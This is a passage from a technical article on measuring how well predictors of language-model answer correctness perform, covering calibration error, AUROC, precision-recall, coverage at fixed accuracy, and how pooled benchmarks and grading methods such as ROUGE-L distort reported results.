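ECE doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low, either. A *reliability diagram* does, by plotting each bin's accuracy against its average score. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence. A histogram of the scores below the diagram, as in scikit-learn's example, shows whether a few bins contain most of the answers.

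Small test sets make ECE too high. Even if every answer in a bin really has an 80% chance of being correct, a bin with 20 answers will rarely contain exactly 16 correct ones. The expected gap for a perfectly calibrated bin with *m* answers and probability *p* is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{\pi m}},$$

which is 0.07 in this case. Positive and negative gaps don't cancel between bins, because ECE uses their absolute values. For a perfectly calibrated predictor with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and 15 bins, the expected ECE is about 0.05 with 500 answers and 0.03 with 2,000.

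Sampling noise matters for the smaller ECE values in published tables. After recalibration, Pinocchio's average ECE on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 was about 0.064, measured on 473 to 624 answers per model. Much of that could be noise, and differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between recalibration methods are too small to interpret on test sets of this size. The increase to between 0.21 and 0.30 on unseen models is far too large for noise to explain.

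## What a warning is worth at a given error rate

A user of a correctness predictor picks one cutoff and, for example, sends every answer that scores below it to a reviewer, but AUROC averages over all possible cutoffs. AUROC is the average share of errors the predictor catches as the share of correct answers it wrongly flags goes from 0 to 100%. A user who can accept false alarms on at most 10% of correct answers can use only the cutoffs in the first tenth of that range, so most of the average is irrelevant to her.

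### The same predictor at three error rates

Suppose a predictor gives each answer a risk score, which is a correctness score with the order reversed. The risk scores of correct answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Those of errors follow the same distribution shifted up by *μ*. The difference between a random error's score and a random correct answer's score then has mean *μ* and standard deviation √2, so

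$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.86, about the same as Pinocchio's, requires *μ* = 1.53.

A cutoff of 1.28 flags 10% of correct answers, because 10% of a standard normal distribution lies above 1.28. The cutoff is 0.25 below the mean of the errors, so it catches Φ(0.25), or 60%, of them. If *π* is the share of all answers that are wrong, *t* the share of errors caught and *f* the share of correct answers flagged, the share of flags that are right is

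$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The table applies this to 1,000 answers.

| Answers that are wrong | Errors flagged | Correct answers flagged | Flags that are right | Errors among unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 299 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 86% | 31% |
| 10% | 60 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 40% | 4.7% |
| 2% | 12 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 11% | 0.9% |

AUROC is 0.86 in every row because the scores within each class stay the same. When half the answers are wrong, most flagged answers are wrong, but so are nearly a third of the unflagged ones. When 2% of answers are wrong, eight out of nine flags are false alarms.

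In the last row, the cutoff catches 12 errors and raises 98 false alarms, so the flags are worth having only if a missed error is at least eight times as harmful as a false alarm. A stricter cutoff that flags 1% of correct answers catches only 21% of the errors, but 30% of its flags are right, so it is worth using if a missed error is at least 2.3 times as harmful as a false alarm. Catching 90% of the errors would mean flagging 40% of the correct answers.

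### Two curves with the same area

Two predictors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at the cutoff a user needs. Predictor A gives 72% of the errors higher risk scores than all the remaining answers, and scores the other errors at random among the correct answers. Predictor B gives 72% of the correct answers lower risk scores than all the remaining answers, and scores the rest at random. A's ROC curve rises vertically to a true positive rate of 0.72, then runs in a straight line to the top right corner. B's rises in a straight line from the origin and reaches the top edge at a false positive rate of 0.28. Both AUROCs are 0.72 + 0.28/2 = 0.86.

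| Correct answers flagged | Errors caught by A | Errors caught with normal scores | Errors caught by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72% | 21% | 4% |
| 10% | 75% | 60% | 36% |
| 30% | 80% | 84% | 100% |

The curves of A and B cross where 22% of correct answers are flagged. A is better for a user who can tolerate few false alarms. If 2% of the answers are wrong and the cutoff flags 1% of the correct ones, 60% of the answers A flags are wrong, compared with 7% of those B flags. B is better for a user who has to catch nearly every error, because it catches 95% of them while flagging 27% of the correct answers, and A would have to flag 82% of the correct answers to catch as many.

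Real curves are less extreme, but their ends can be worse than the area suggests. *Using theoretical ROC curves for analysing machine learning binary classifiers* (2019) reports that measured ROC curves quite commonly dip below the diagonal near 0 or 1. A dip near 0 means that the answers with the highest risk scores are less likely to be errors than answers picked at random. A strict cutoff flags only those answers, so it helps to check that end of the curve before relying on one.

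### Hand's objection

The statistician David Hand argued in 2009 that AUROC is incoherent as a summary of the losses from mistakes. His argument starts from a user's best choice of cutoff. If a false alarm has a loss of *c* and a missed error has a loss of 1 − *c*, scaled to add up to 1, the user minimizes expected loss by flagging an answer when its probability of being wrong is above *c*.

AUROC can be written as an average over such users. Draw an answer at random, set *c* equal to that answer's probability of being wrong, and work out the cost per answer with the best cutoff for that *c*. If the probability of error rises steadily with the risk score, the average over all draws is

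$$2\pi(1-\pi)(1-\text{AUROC}).$$

A higher AUROC therefore means a lower average loss, but the values of *c* in that average come from the predictor's own scores. AUROC judges a predictor that puts most answers near a 50% chance of error mainly as if missed errors and false alarms were equally bad, and one that puts most answers near 2% mainly as if a missed error were 49 times as bad as a false alarm. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) calls this nonsensical, because the relative severity of the two mistakes "is a property of the problem, not the instrument", and so should be the same for any two predictors on the same task.

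Hand instead proposed the *H-measure*, which averages over a cost distribution fixed in advance. *Dynamic Ensemble Learning for Credit Scoring* (2020), which uses the measure, describes this as a beta distribution, one of a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1.

According to *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015), defenders of AUROC rejected Hand's assumptions as unnatural and showed that AUROC is consistent under slightly different ones, with no need to guess a distribution of losses from errors. Hand assumes that users pick the cutoff that minimizes their expected loss. If the cutoff is instead the score of a randomly chosen answer, regardless of the losses, the expected loss falls linearly as AUROC rises, and the line is the same for every predictor tested on the same answers.

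Both results are mathematically sound, so the disagreement is about what kind of user to assume. The reply fits someone who has no control over the cutoff or hasn't thought about it, while Hand's account fits someone who chooses it deliberately. His measure then needs a guess about how serious that person considers a false alarm compared with a missed error. Anyone who roughly knows this doesn't need either average and can compare predictors at the cutoff that suits them.

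### Precision and recall

*Precision* is the share of flags that are right, and *recall* is the share of errors that are flagged. In the example with 2% errors, precision was 11% and recall 60%. A precision-recall curve plots one against the other at every cutoff. The area under it, AUPRC, is usually computed as average precision,

$$\text{AUPRC} = \sum_k (R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k,$$

where $P_k$ and $R_k$ are precision and recall at the *k*-th cutoff, starting from the strictest.

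Unlike AUROC, AUPRC depends on the base rate. A predictor that gives every answer the same score has an AUPRC equal to the share of answers that are wrong. The predictor with normal scores has an AUPRC of about 0.86 if half the answers are wrong and about 0.20 if 2% are. The 0.20 is poor in absolute terms but ten times what guessing would achieve.

When 2% of answers are wrong, the same predictor's AUPRC rises from 0.20 to 0.996 if correct answers, rather than errors, are the positive class, and guessing gets 0.98. Readers therefore can't interpret an AUPRC unless the paper states both the positive class and the base rate. Joining the points of the curve with straight lines can also make the area too large, as Agnimo and colleagues point out. If a predictor gives every answer the same score, this method produces an area of (1 + error rate)/2, which is 0.51 instead of 0.02 in this example.

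Hayes and colleagues report that Pinocchio's AUPRC averaged 0.867 over three target models, with errors as the positive class. Stated confidence scored 0.576. About 47% of the answers in this test were wrong, so guessing would score roughly 0.47.

The best reported *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.782 for Pinocchio and 0.642 for answer length. Flagging every answer would score about the same as answer length, with a precision of 0.47, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.64. The best F1 reported for stated confidence was 0.405, so the search for its cutoff can't have included one that flags every answer.

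### Accepting only the best answers

Selective prediction turns the problem around and asks how good the accepted answers are. A *risk-coverage curve* is made by accepting answers from the highest correctness score down and plotting the share of accepted answers that are wrong against the share accepted. The *accuracy-rejection curve* has the same information, with accuracy in place of risk and the share rejected in place of coverage. The seven answers used earlier to introduce AUROC give these values:

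| Cutoff | Coverage | Correct among accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 14% | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 57% | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| 0.6 | 71% | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 4 of 7 | 57% |

*Coverage at a fixed accuracy* is the largest share of answers that a user can accept while keeping accuracy at or above a target. For a target of 80%, it is 71% here. Accuracy doesn't always fall as coverage rises. For example, the cutoff of 0.8 accepts fewer answers than the cutoff of 0.6 but has lower accuracy.

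All of these measures depend on the target model as well as the predictor. At full coverage, accuracy is the target model's accuracy *p*. A useless predictor has a flat accuracy-rejection curve, and the area under it is *p*. For a perfect predictor, the area is *p* − *p* ln *p*. A perfect predictor for a model that is right half the time therefore scores 0.85, while a useless predictor for a model that is right 90% of the time scores 0.90.

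Published results show this effect. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Liu and Zhu, 2026) reports both AUROC and the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AURAC) for a score computed from logits.

| Target model and questions | AUROC | AURAC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-4B, CoQA | 0.730 | 0.486 |
| Gemma4-4B, emrQA | 0.740 | 0.750 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, emrQA | 0.770 | 0.604 |

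On emrQA, a set of questions about medical records, the score was better at ranking Qwen's answers than Gemma's, but its AURAC was much lower for Qwen, probably because Gemma answered more questions correctly. AURAC can be used to compare predictors on the same set of answers, but across models or datasets it reflects both the quality of the predictor and the quality of the answers.

The *prediction-rejection ratio* (PRR) removes most of this dependence. It measures how far a predictor gets from random rejection toward perfect rejection:

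$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{area}_{\text{predictor}} - \text{area}_{\text{random}}}{\text{area}_{\text{perfect}} - \text{area}_{\text{random}}}.$$

A useless predictor has a PRR of 0 and a perfect one has a PRR of 1, whatever the target model's accuracy. Between these extremes, PRR still varies slightly with accuracy. The predictor with normal scores has a PRR of about 0.77 if half the answers are wrong and about 0.81 if 2% are.

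Coverage at a fixed accuracy is the most practical of these measures and the most sensitive to the target model. With the same normal scores, a user who wants 90% accuracy can accept about 25% of the answers from a model that is right 50% of the time, and about 80% from a model that is right 80% of the time. If the model is right 90% of the time, the user can accept every answer without a predictor.

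### What Pinocchio's AUROC bought

Hayes and colleagues tested how many answers a system could accept automatically, for example when an agent is about to send an email or make a trade. The table shows Pinocchio's coverage at two accuracy targets.

| Target model | Coverage at 90% accuracy | Coverage at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 29.3% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.2% | 16.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 26.9% | 21.3% |

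These figures are close to those from the normal example. With an AUROC of 0.86 and a target model that is right 53% of the time, as in this test, coverage would be about 30% at 90% accuracy and 15% at 95%. So with an AUROC that sounds high, a user can accept only around a third of the answers, and one in ten of those is still wrong. That error rate may be fine for drafting replies that someone will read, but it is high for irreversible actions.

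Coverage is limited largely because the test questions are deliberately difficult. It would be much higher on easier questions if Pinocchio ranked their answers equally well. No baseline came close to Pinocchio's coverage at the same accuracy.

The figures for 95% accuracy are also imprecise. Each model has roughly 650 answers in the test set, so 14.4% is about 94 answers, around five of them wrong. One or two more errors near the top of the ranking could change the coverage substantially. A user would also have to choose the cutoff in advance from a sample of graded answers, and might miss the 95% target on new ones. Some errors would get past almost any cutoff, since 48 wrong answers in the test set had scores above 0.9. Many of these were responses to questions about images, and they sounded plausible but didn't match the picture.

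Hayes and colleagues also simulated a help desk where people review the lowest-scoring answers first. Reviewers had to examine 78% to 79% of the answers to reach 95% "system accuracy", compared with 100% when they reviewed answers in random order, so using the scores reduced their work by about a fifth.

It isn't clear what system accuracy means here. If it covers all answers and reviewers correct every error they see, random review would reach 95% after about 89% of the answers, because 5% of all answers could remain wrong. By the same definition, the normal example would need review of only about 62% with a predictor. The figure of 100% makes more sense if the target applies only to unreviewed answers, since random review never improves those. But then the review shares should match the coverage figures, and only Qwen3.5's does, with 21% coverage leaving 79% to review. For GPT-5-mini, 14%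 coverage would leave 86%. This ambiguity makes it hard to use the saving to plan staffing.

A simulated medical service gives more favorable results, but the main test is a safer guide. With a cutoff of 0.9, the simulated service accepts 27% of the answers, and 4.1% of those are wrong. The simulation's AUROC is 0.898, whereas Pinocchio's AUROCs in the main test were only 0.63 to 0.77 on the individual benchmarks the simulation draws from. The simulation also uses 1,006 answers, about twice as many as the test set contains from those benchmarks, so it may include answers that Pinocchio was trained on.

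### Whether the choice of measure changes the winner

If different measures rank predictors differently, a comparison based on AUROC alone could recommend the wrong one. In May 2026, Agnimo and colleagues checked whether this happens with 46 uncertainty scores, most of which need white-box access. They used three open models from 2023 (Mistral-7B and two sizes of Llama 2) and four tasks: staying faithful to a supplied text, answering short factual questions, writing long factual answers, and declining to describe things that don't exist. For each of the 12 combinations of model and task, they ranked the scores by AUROC, AUPRC, PRR and rank calibration.

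*Rank calibration* asks whether answers with higher uncertainty are consistently worse on average. Unlike ordinary calibration, it doesn't need scores that are probabilities, so recalibration is unnecessary. It also works with answers graded on a scale, while AUROC needs each one to be right or wrong. Agnimo and colleagues measured it in three steps:

1. Sort the answers by uncertainty and divide them into ten groups of equal size.
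2. Rank the groups by uncertainty, lowest first, and by average quality, highest first.
3. Take the difference between each group's two ranks, divide it by ten, and average over the groups.

The result is the *rank-calibration error* (RCE). The RCE is 0.02 if only two neighboring groups are swapped, since each is off by one rank, and 0.5 if the order is completely reversed.

A score with a low RCE can still be poor at separating correct answers from wrong ones. Suppose accuracy rises in even steps from 50% in the most uncertain group to 59% in the least uncertain. The RCE is 0 because the groups are in perfect order, but the AUROC is only about 0.53, so the score is nearly useless for catching errors.

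The measures mostly ranked the scores in a similar order. Across the 12 combinations, the rank correlation with AUROC was 0.91 to 0.98 for PRR, 0.86 to 0.99 for AUPRC, and 0.72 to 0.96 for RCE, with the sign reversed for RCE because a lower RCE is better. Changing the task affected the order of the scores far more than changing the measure did.

Agreement with RCE was weakest for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on short factual questions, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.74. Noise is probably part of the reason. Llama-2-7B answered only about 130 of 1,767 questions correctly, an average of 13 per group, so chance can easily put neighboring groups in the wrong order. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-2-13B had slightly fewer correct answers than Mistral-7B and a correlation of 0.92.

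AUROC and PRR can also be highly correlated over 46 scores and still rank the top few differently, and a user would choose from those few. When Llama-2-7B was asked about nonexistent things, SentenceSAR tied for the highest AUROC at 0.64, while AttentionScore had 0.60. AttentionScore had the higher PRR, 0.17 to 0.13. Both gaps are about the same size as the bootstrap standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.05, so neither order is certain.

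AUROC is therefore a reasonable way to narrow a long list of predictors, at least for models like these. To choose among the last few, a user would do better to compare their precision or coverage at the cutoff she plans to use, on answers with a realistic error rate.

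## How test sets and grading raise or lower AUROC

The AUROC in a paper depends on the test questions and the grader as well as on the predictor. Changing the questions or the grader can raise or lower it by 0.1 or more, even if the predictor's score for each answer stays the same.

### Pooling easy and hard tasks

Suppose a test set combines two benchmarks of 100 questions each, and the target model gets 90% of the first right and 10% of the second. A predictor gives every answer from the first benchmark a score of 1 and every answer from the second a score of 0, so its scores depend only on the benchmark's name. Within each benchmark all scores tie, and AUROC is 0.5. The combined set has 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, which make 10,000 pairs:

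| Correct answer from | Incorrect answer from | Pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First benchmark | Second benchmark | 90 × 90 = 8,100 | 8,100 |
| First benchmark | First benchmark | 90 × 10 = 900 | 450 |
| Second benchmark | Second benchmark | 10 × 90 = 900 | 450 |
| Second benchmark | First benchmark | 10 × 10 = 100 | 0 |

The predictor gets 9,000 points, so its pooled AUROC is 0.90 even though it hasn't judged a single answer.

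Pooled AUROC is always a weighted average of two parts. If *w* is the share of pairs in which both answers come from the same group,

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{between}},$$

where $A_{\text{within}}$ is the AUROC over pairs from the same group and $A_{\text{between}}$ the AUROC over pairs from different groups. In the example, *w* is 0.18 and $A_{\text{between}}$ is 8,100/8,200, or 0.988, so the average is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90. The more groups there are, the less the comparisons within them count. With 20 groups of the same size and accuracy, *w* is only 0.05.

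The groups can also be single questions, if the target model answers each one several times. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, studied how well the certainty in a model's token probabilities predicts correctness, using five open reasoning models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. In one breakdown, AUROC was 0.801 on pairs of answers to different questions but 0.583 on pairs of answers to the same question. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, barely affected by the weaker result, because 99.05% of the pairs were of answers to different questions.

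Which AUROC figure matters depends on how the predictor will be used. A company whose customers ask about everything from arithmetic to case law benefits from a predictor that gives lower scores to answers about case law. A law firm needs a predictor that can tell right answers from wrong ones among legal questions, and someone choosing the best of ten answers to one question needs a predictor that can do so among those ten. Zhou and colleagues combined the ability to compare questions with the ability to compare answers to the same question. Their method uses certainty early in the response to decide how many answers to generate, then weights the answers' votes by certainty near the end. Compared with a majority vote over 256 answers, it generated 82.4% fewer tokens and raised accuracy from 78.71% to 79.54%. Most of the benefit was the saving in tokens, which came from recognizing easy questions.

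### How much the benchmarks contribute to Pinocchio's AUROC

Pinocchio, the trained model that scores a question and answer together, had a pooled AUROC of 0.863 on a test set drawn from 20 benchmarks. The target models' accuracy ranged from 17% to 88% across the benchmarks. Hayes and colleagues list each benchmark's size and accuracy, which is enough to calculate two figures they don't report.

Only about 4% of the pairs compare two answers from the same benchmark. Scoring each answer by its benchmark's accuracy would give an AUROC of about 0.75. This calculation uses accuracies from the test answers themselves, but accuracies from the training data would probably do almost as well. A table of 20 benchmark accuracies would therefore beat every baseline in the main comparison, the best of which reached 0.649. Pinocchio's AUROC is about 0.11 higher than that table's, which is roughly half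 its advantage over the published baselines.

Pinocchio does still rank answers within benchmarks. Its AUROC averaged 0.793 over the 20, ranging from 0.557 to 0.958:

| Benchmark | Subject | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | Mixed reasoning, mathematics and code | 0.958 |
| MathVista | Mathematics with images | 0.944 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 0.773 |
| ChemBench | Chemistry | 0.671 |
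| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.653 |
| HLE-Multimodal | Expert questions with images | 0.557 |

The individual figures are rough. HLE-Multimodal, for example, has only about 11 correct answers in the test set, so the standard error is about 0.1. But the differences are large enough to matter to users. A chemist who adopted Pinocchio because of the 0.863 AUROC should expect one closer to 0.67.

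Pinocchio's AUROC was 0.724 on the eight easiest benchmarks, where accuracy was at least 65%, compared with 0.909 on the five of medium difficulty and 0.840 on the seven hardest. Hayes and colleagues connect the low figure to errors being rare on easy benchmarks. But AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of errors, so the errors on these benchmarks must also be harder to tell from correct answers.

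Pooling still affects the AUROC of 0.813, obtained without the names of the benchmark and the target model, because the source of a question is often recognizable from the question itself. For example, ARC-AGI consists of grid puzzles, and VizWiz of photographs taken by blind people. When Hayes and colleagues left the question blank, the AUROC was 0.805, but they emptied only the question field. Pinocchio apparently still had the benchmark's name, which alone could account for much of that AUROC.

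### Ranking answers to the same question

A better test compares answers to the same question. Hayes and colleagues took the 397 test questions that some of the seven models in the training data answered correctly and others incorrectly. These questions had 2,389 answers, about six each. A predictor that ignored the answers would give every answer to a question the same score, so its AUROC within each question would be 0.5. Pinocchio's within-question AUROC averaged 0.726.

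They checked this with a permutation test, which works in three steps:

1. Keep Pinocchio's scores as they are, but shuffle the correct and incorrect labels among the answers to each question. If three of seven answers were correct, three randomly chosen answers now count as correct.
2. Compute the pooled AUROC with the shuffled labels.
3. Repeat many times, and compare the results with the AUROC for the real labels.

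Shuffling labels within each question preserves the question's difficulty, so the shuffled AUROCs show how well the scores would do by tracking difficulty alone. The AUROC for the real labels, 0.742, was higher than all of them (*p* < 0.0001). *PARALLAX* (2026), a study of hallucination detectors, instead shuffles labels across the whole test set. This gives an average AUROC of 0.5 for any fixed set of scores, so it can't reveal a predictor that has learned only which questions are hard.

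The permutation test does not rule out another shortcut. The answers to each question came from different models, and Pinocchio's input normally includes the model's name, so it could have beaten the shuffled labels just by scoring answers from the more accurate models higher. Hayes and colleagues therefore kept one model's name in the input, replaced its answer with each of the other models' answers to the same question, and scored every combination. If the name determined the scores, they would not follow the correctness of the new answer, but they did, with an AUROC of 0.705 over 14,687 combinations. That total appears to include each answer under its own model's name, which accounts for about one combination in six. The AUROC also seems to pool all the questions, so differences in difficulty may raise it a little.

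Together, these tests show that Pinocchio uses the answer as well as the difficulty of the question, but not that it checks whether the answer is true. Models have recognizable styles, and Pinocchio might give high scores to text that reads like a strong model's work, regardless of which model is named as the source. Testing several answers from one model to the same question would rule that out.

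| Comparison | Answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Main test, pooled | 1,953 | 0.863 |
| Main test without names, pooled | 1,953 | 0.813 |
| Average within 20 benchmarks | 1,955 | 0.793 |
| Questions with disagreement, pooled | 2,389 | 0.742 |
| Questions with disagreement, average within each question | 2,389 | 0.726 |

These figures come from different sets of answers, so subtracting one from another doesn't measure the contribution of difficulty. The questions with disagreement exclude those that every model got right or every model got wrong, where knowing the difficulty helps most. This is probably why pooling adds only 0.016 on that subset.

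Semantic entropy gives every answer to a question the same score, so it can't rank those answers. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, point out that such a method has a within-question AUROC of exactly 0.5, however high its pooled AUROC. They report both measures but use pooled AUROC as their main result, which they describe as standard practice.

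### Questions that appear in both training and test

A trained predictor can also get a high AUROC by remembering questions that appear in both the training and test data. Sharma and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and trained on 75% of the questions the model could sometimes answer. If they had instead split individual answers at random, the average test answer would have had about seven other answers to the same question in the training data, many worded almost identically. If the training data contained four copies of "The Danube", all graded correct, a classifier could give a fifth copy a high score without learning any general sign of correctness.

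Sharma and colleagues kept all answers to a question in the same set, either training or test, and found that having the same questions in both sets can inflate results. They name an earlier detector, HARP, whose released code splits the data by answer, which allows this overlap. The overlap also biases comparisons with untrained methods such as self-consistency, which do not benefit from it.

The same risk arises when several target models answer the same questions, which is why Pinocchio's training and test sets have no questions in common. Separating the questions may not be enough if a dataset contains near-copies, such as TriviaQA's three questions about pints, because a random split could put two of them in the training set and one in the test set. Keeping each cluster of similar questions in the same set would be safer.

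Predictors can also exploit the way a benchmark was built. If its false answers differ in style from its true ones, a classifier can learn the style. *PARALLAX* checks for this by comparing each detector with a baseline that uses only the text. Of the AUROCs above 0.85 on Llama-3.3-70B, only three met its requirements of a lead of more than 0.05 over this baseline and a confidence interval that stays above 0.80. Requiring a lead over a text baseline is sensible for detectors said to find a signal inside the target model. For a text-only predictor, it matters more whether the same clues would be present in real use.

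### Grading by shared words

Many papers grade free-form answers with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, allowing gaps. If the sequence has *L* words, the answer *n* and the reference *m*, the usual score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2L}{n+m}.$$

A common rule counts an answer as correct if this score is at least 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives the example of a model asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written that replies "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The answer has 12 words and shares one with the reference, "1813", so it scores 2 × 1/(12 + 1) = 0.15 and the rule marks it wrong. When the reference is a single word, the rule marks as wrong every answer longer than five words. But "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against a reference of "24 episodes" and counts as correct.

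The paper graded answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three question-answering datasets both with this rule and with GPT-4o-mini as judge. When the prompt contained no example answers, Mistral's accuracy on Natural Questions was 7.8% under the rule and 39.0% under the judge, so at least four-fifths of the answers the judge accepted must have failed the rule.

Three people rated 200 of Mistral's answers to test which grader was closer to human opinion. The judge agreed with them much more than the rule did (0.723 against 0.142 on the paper's measure of agreement). The sample was chosen to include many answers on which the graders differed, so the gap would be smaller on a random sample.

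The next table shows what happened to AUROC, averaged over the three datasets. Perplexity and length-normalized entropy use token probabilities, and Eigenscore uses activations.

| Score | Mistral, word overlap | Mistral, judge | Llama, word overlap | Llama, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.908 | 0.644 | 0.790 | 0.643 |
| Eigenscore | 0.817 | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.686 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.782 | 0.712 | 0.751 | 0.760 |
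| Perplexity | 0.737 | 0.570 | 0.715 | 0.725 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.679 | 0.633 | 0.547 | 0.617 |

With word-overlap grading, answer length had the highest AUROC in the table for both models. Switching to the judge lowered every AUROC for Mistral but raised three of Llama's five. Semantic entropy had a fairly stable AUROC, which was the highest for both models under the judge.

The paper's headline figure, a fall of up to 45.9%, is for Mistral's perplexity on Natural Questions, where AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper divides the difference by the lower number. Dividing by the original number gives a fall of 31%.

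The paper also seems to have raised some AUROCs by choosing each score's direction (whether a high score predicts a correct or an incorrect answer) to fit the labels. Reversing the direction turns an AUROC of 0.4 into 0.6. Of the 108 AUROCs from prompts without example answers, 12 are between 0.50 and 0.52 and none is below 0.50. If the directions had been fixed in advance, a few of the AUROCs near 0.50 should have fallen below it.

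Length still predicted correctness fairly well when the judge graded the answers, because incorrect answers actually tended to be longer. When the prompt included five example answers, the average length of several sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, close to semantic entropy's 0.732. For the newer models in Pinocchio's test, length had an AUROC of only 0.566. Length takes almost no computation to measure, so there is little reason to omit it as a baseline.

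### When the grader and the predictor share a bias

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, explain why some grading errors do more damage than others. If the errors are unrelated to the predictor's scores, they only pull AUROC toward 0.5. Suppose that a share *p* of the answers labelled correct really are correct, and so are a share *q* of the answers labelled incorrect. If *A* is the true AUROC, the measured one is on average

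$$A_{\text{measured}} = \frac{1}{2} + (p-q)\left(A - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

If half the answers are correct and 10% of the labels are wrong at random, *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.1, so a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74. These errors shrink the distance between each predictor's AUROC and 0.5 by the same factor, which makes differences between predictors harder to detect but doesn't favor any predictor.

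Grading errors that correlate with a predictor's scores can produce a high measured AUROC even when the true AUROC is 0.5. Suppose a test set has 50 short answers and 50 long ones, with 25 correct in each group. A predictor that gives every short answer one score and every long answer a lower one has a true AUROC of 0.5. Suppose the grader judges short answers accurately but marks every long answer wrong. It then labels 25 short answers correct, and 25 short and 50 long ones incorrect. Each answer labelled correct ties with the 25 short incorrect ones and outscores the 50 long ones, so the measured AUROC is (12.5 + 50)/75 = 0.83.

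Real methods can have this bias without using length explicitly. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it falls with every added token. If each token has a probability of 0.9, an answer with five tokens has a probability of 0.59 and one with 30 tokens has a probability of 0.04. A method that gives improbable answers low scores will therefore tend to give long answers low scores, and a grader based on word overlap will also tend to grade long answers lower.

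Santilli and colleagues tested eight methods with seven graders on four models and four datasets, and the ranking of the methods changed with the grader. Length baselines were competitive under graders based on word overlap or vector similarity, but ranked last when language models did the grading. Four people also labelled each of 450 answers, and the language-model graders matched their labels most closely.

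One alternative, the recall version of ROUGE-L, measures only how much of the reference appears in the answer, so extra words don't lower the score. But an answer that lists several candidates also gets full credit if one of them is right.

Training a predictor on biased grades makes a shared bias worse, because the predictor learns the bias directly. Pedapati and colleagues' regression runs this risk because its features and grades both depend on ROUGE. As recently as October 2026, Sharma and colleagues graded answers by similarity, using ROUGE-L and BLEURT, a trained measure, instead of a language-model judge.

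Language-model judges can share other biases with a predictor, such as a preference for a certain writing style. Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same model as the judge and as part of the predictor, because its mistakes would then affect both the labels and the predictions. Pinocchio's test comes close to this on five of its 20 benchmarks, where GPT-5-mini grades answers, including its own. Hayes and colleagues audited 12,972 labels and found problems in 18 (0.14%). Errors that rare would hardly change AUROC, but the researchers don't say whether people did the checking.

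Labelling refusals as errors can also raise AUROC. In one setting in *The Illusion of Progress*, Llama refused to answer 924 of 4,150 questions from SQuAD, and these refusals made up about 27% of its errors. A predictor that gave refusals the lowest score and ranked everything else at random would have an AUROC of about 0.64, which is as good as several of the detectors in the table above.

### Ambiguous questions and questions with several answers

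Most test sets contain clear questions with one right answer. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compared such questions with two other kinds. GPT-5 rewrote each of 539 questions in three versions, which people checked and edited. The first version has a single answer. The second has several, and any one of them counts as correct, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third lacks a vital detail, as in "When was that building constructed?", and only a request for clarification counts as correct.

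The paper tested 16 methods on five target models. The table gives AUROCs for two of them, stated confidence and the degree measure, which compares repeated answers. Both need only text. Each method's last column combines the ambiguous and single-answer questions.

| Target model | Stated confidence: one answer | Several answers | One answer and ambiguous | Degree measure: one answer | Several answers | One answer and ambiguous |
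|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.691 | 0.607 | 0.651 | 0.823 | 0.794 | 0.792 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.723 | 0.676 | 0.711 | 0.753 | 0.715 | 0.676 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.793 | 0.701 | 0.773 | 0.720 | 0.738 | 0.666 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.819 | 0.519 | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.612 | 0.727 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.921 | 0.625 | 0.662 | 0.730 | 0.574 | 0.648 |

Adding the ambiguous questions lowered AUROC in 79 of the 80 combinations of method and model. The exception was the probability of the whole answer on GPT-4.1, where AUROC rose by 0.007, well within sampling error. The methods' performance also declined in a smaller test on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6.

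Questions with many correct answers and questions that are ambiguous cause opposite problems. If asked five times to name a desert animal, a model might answer camel, scorpion, lizard, snake and fox. All five answers are correct, but their semantic entropy is the highest possible for five answers, so they look like guesses. If asked about "that building", a model may give the date of the same building every time. The answers then agree perfectly, even though the question doesn't identify which building the user meant.

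Questions with several valid answers did not always lower AUROC. For example, they did not lower the degree measure's AUROC for Qwen. The paper suggests that smaller models may have learned only one of the valid answers and repeat it, so their answers vary less than those of a model that has learned them all.

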